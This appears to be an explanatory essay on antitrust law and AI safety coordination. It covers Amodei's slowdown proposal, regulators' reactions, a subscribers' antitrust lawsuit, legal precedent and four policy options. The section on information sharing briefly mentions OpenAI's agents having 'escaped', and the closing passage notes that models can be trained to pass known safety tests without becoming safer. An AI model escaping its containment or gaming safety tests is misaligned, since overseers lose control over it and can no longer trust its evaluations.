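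*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed some version of the idea within hours. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would leave customers worse off, because they would wait longer for better products while the models that worried Amodei kept improving inside the companies.

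Smaller competitors were hostile. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not make the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with those companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives reward haste, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares.

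A slowdown protects the leader's position if every developer has to improve at the same slower rate. But if everyone has to stop at the same level of ability until safety testing catches up, followers can reach the leader's level.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was also wary. He said on 15 September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The combination worried him more than either part would alone. Regulation can keep newcomers out, and an exemption can let firms already in the market stop competing with one another.

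Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already allowed genuine cooperation on safety, Mondaq reports. Kanter is right that any developer may slow down by itself. But in the example, a developer that slows down while its rival races has its profit cut from 20 to 10. It would have to attract many customers through safety to make up the difference.

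Stanley Woodward, who now leads the antitrust division, was the most open to the idea. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said that the government was considering new guidance but that no company had asked for a meeting. By early October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

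### The subscribers' lawsuit

OpenAI didn't wait for a waiver, as Altman said two days after the essay. The next day Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. On 18 September four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and are seeking an injunction and triple damages on behalf of themselves and other subscribers.

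The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails, say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors who hope to profit from the result.

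Public statements can be evidence of an agreement, but four executives can share the opinion that AI is moving too fast without having promised one another anything. The plaintiffs will need to show what the companies agreed to do and how much better their subscriptions would have been without that agreement. The weeks of private talks that Lehane described may matter more than the essay, depending on whether the companies discussed security flaws or their plans for future models.

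SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and take the claims against it to private arbitration. In November the judge refused to separate it from the others (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies had an unlawful agreement.

### What the law allows

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Plaintiffs don't have to prove that such an agreement harmed competition, and the firms can't defend it by showing that their prices were reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", considering how much market power the firms have, how the agreement affects competition, and whether the firms could have got the same benefits with fewer restrictions.

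An agreement to slow down AI development looks a lot like a limit on output. Authorities have treated agreements to hold back technology as serious offences. In 1969 the largest American carmakers settled a federal case that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. AI developers would reply that, unlike pollution controls, which protect the public, the technology they want to delay endangers it.

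An American court might refuse to consider that argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court answered that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful, and that Congress must decide that question. An antitrust expert on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason not to let agencies balance safety against competition. Amodei's case for slowing down, that commercial rivalry makes a dangerous technology more dangerous, is close to the engineers' argument.

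Sharing information about threats is much safer legally than agreeing on release dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement saying that companies could normally exchange technical details of cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents escaped. Anthropic could then fix the same weakness and still release its next model whenever it liked. But if the two agreed not to release a model before March, customers who wanted a new one sooner couldn't get it from either company.

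Some information falls between these cases. If a developer tells its rivals how well its unreleased model did on a test of hacking skills, they can prepare better defences. But they also learn how far ahead or behind they are, and a company with a comfortable lead can then compete less hard, even without an agreement to do so. Efforts to stop copying also have mixed effects. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together by April to prevent Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). This may improve security, but it also holds back the fast followers that keep the leaders' prices down.

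The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, and if the partners register with the government, damages are limited to the actual loss. These protections suit a shared testing laboratory better than a promise to do less research.

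A company can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, then in August withdrew a letter it had given another company in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). These letters don't bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, so one wouldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing. Only Congress can create a new exemption that would prevent such lawsuits.

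### Four ways to coordinate

Developers could get a waiver from Congress, rely on guidance from the agencies, or join talks led by the government. Congress could also make rules that bind every developer without an agreement between them.

| Option | Safety gained | Risk of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Potentially large, if all the leading developers join and comply | High |
| Agency guidance | Moderate | Low |
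| Government-led talks | Small while the commitments are voluntary | Moderate |
| Binding rules for all | Potentially the largest within one country | Moderate or high, depending on the cost to newcomers |

A waiver is the only one of the four that would let developers legally agree on a pace among themselves. But it wouldn't bind anyone who stayed out, so the members would soon want the government to restrain outsiders too, the combination that worried Ferguson. Exemptions are also hard to remove. Congress gave insurers a partial one in 1945 and didn't end it for health insurance until 2021. A waiver would be less dangerous if it expired after a year or two, admitted small developers, and required a government official to attend every meeting.

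The evaluators in Amodei's plan would make cheating easier to detect. Cartels also need to detect cheating, so the evaluators' independence is important. *The American Conservative*'s *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A public body that chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers would remove much of that conflict of interest.

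Guidance has more support among specialists than an exemption does. Most of the contributors whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes opposed an exemption, and several of them wanted guidance instead. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In a famous example that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product.

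Suppose that guidance leads the developers in the two-developer example to share information about threats, and that this halves the chance of an accident. If an accident would cost the public $1,000 billion, the public's expected loss when both race falls from $140 billion to $40 billion, with very little risk to competition. But the gain from racing rises from $10 billion to $15 billion, because racing is now safer for the developers too, so guidance would not end the race.

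The government has already started talks of a kind. On 29 September, six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". They promised internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings to develop standards, but the accord is voluntary (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is hardly a slowdown, since President Trump had already rejected one.

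Official encouragement wouldn't make a private agreement legal either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for propping up petrol prices, and said that tacit approval from government employees would not have given them immunity. The accord also allows for its standards to become law later, and if they do, six of the industry's most powerful companies will have written the first draft of that law.

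Binding rules deal with the race most directly. In the example, a penalty of more than $10 billion for racing would make careful work the better choice for each developer, whatever its rival did, without the two having to communicate. Amodei called regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective way to control the pace. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and the pace of frontier development. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "still woefully inadequate" and doubts that taking part in the race is a good way to spread it.

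No such federal law exists yet. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or allow the suspension of dangerous systems, but none had passed by late November, according to Tam in *United States*. California already makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, New York's law takes effect in January, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These state laws set safety rules for individual developers but don't set a common pace.

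Even good rules can entrench large firms. A $10 million audit costs a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.02 per cent of that revenue, but it costs a developer with $50 million 20 per cent. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to build one. The government could pay for a newcomer's first audit. National rules also don't bind developers abroad, and if foreign models caught up, support for the rules would probably collapse.

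What a rule requires matters as much as whom it covers. If no developer may release a more capable model before a fixed date, developers can't release one sooner by doing extra safety work. If developers may sell a model once it passes a demanding test, the first to make a safe one gets the customers, and that developer could be a newcomer. But developers that know the test in advance can train their models to pass it without making them much safer. Regulators would therefore need to hire enough experts of their own to write new tests regularly and keep some of them secret.
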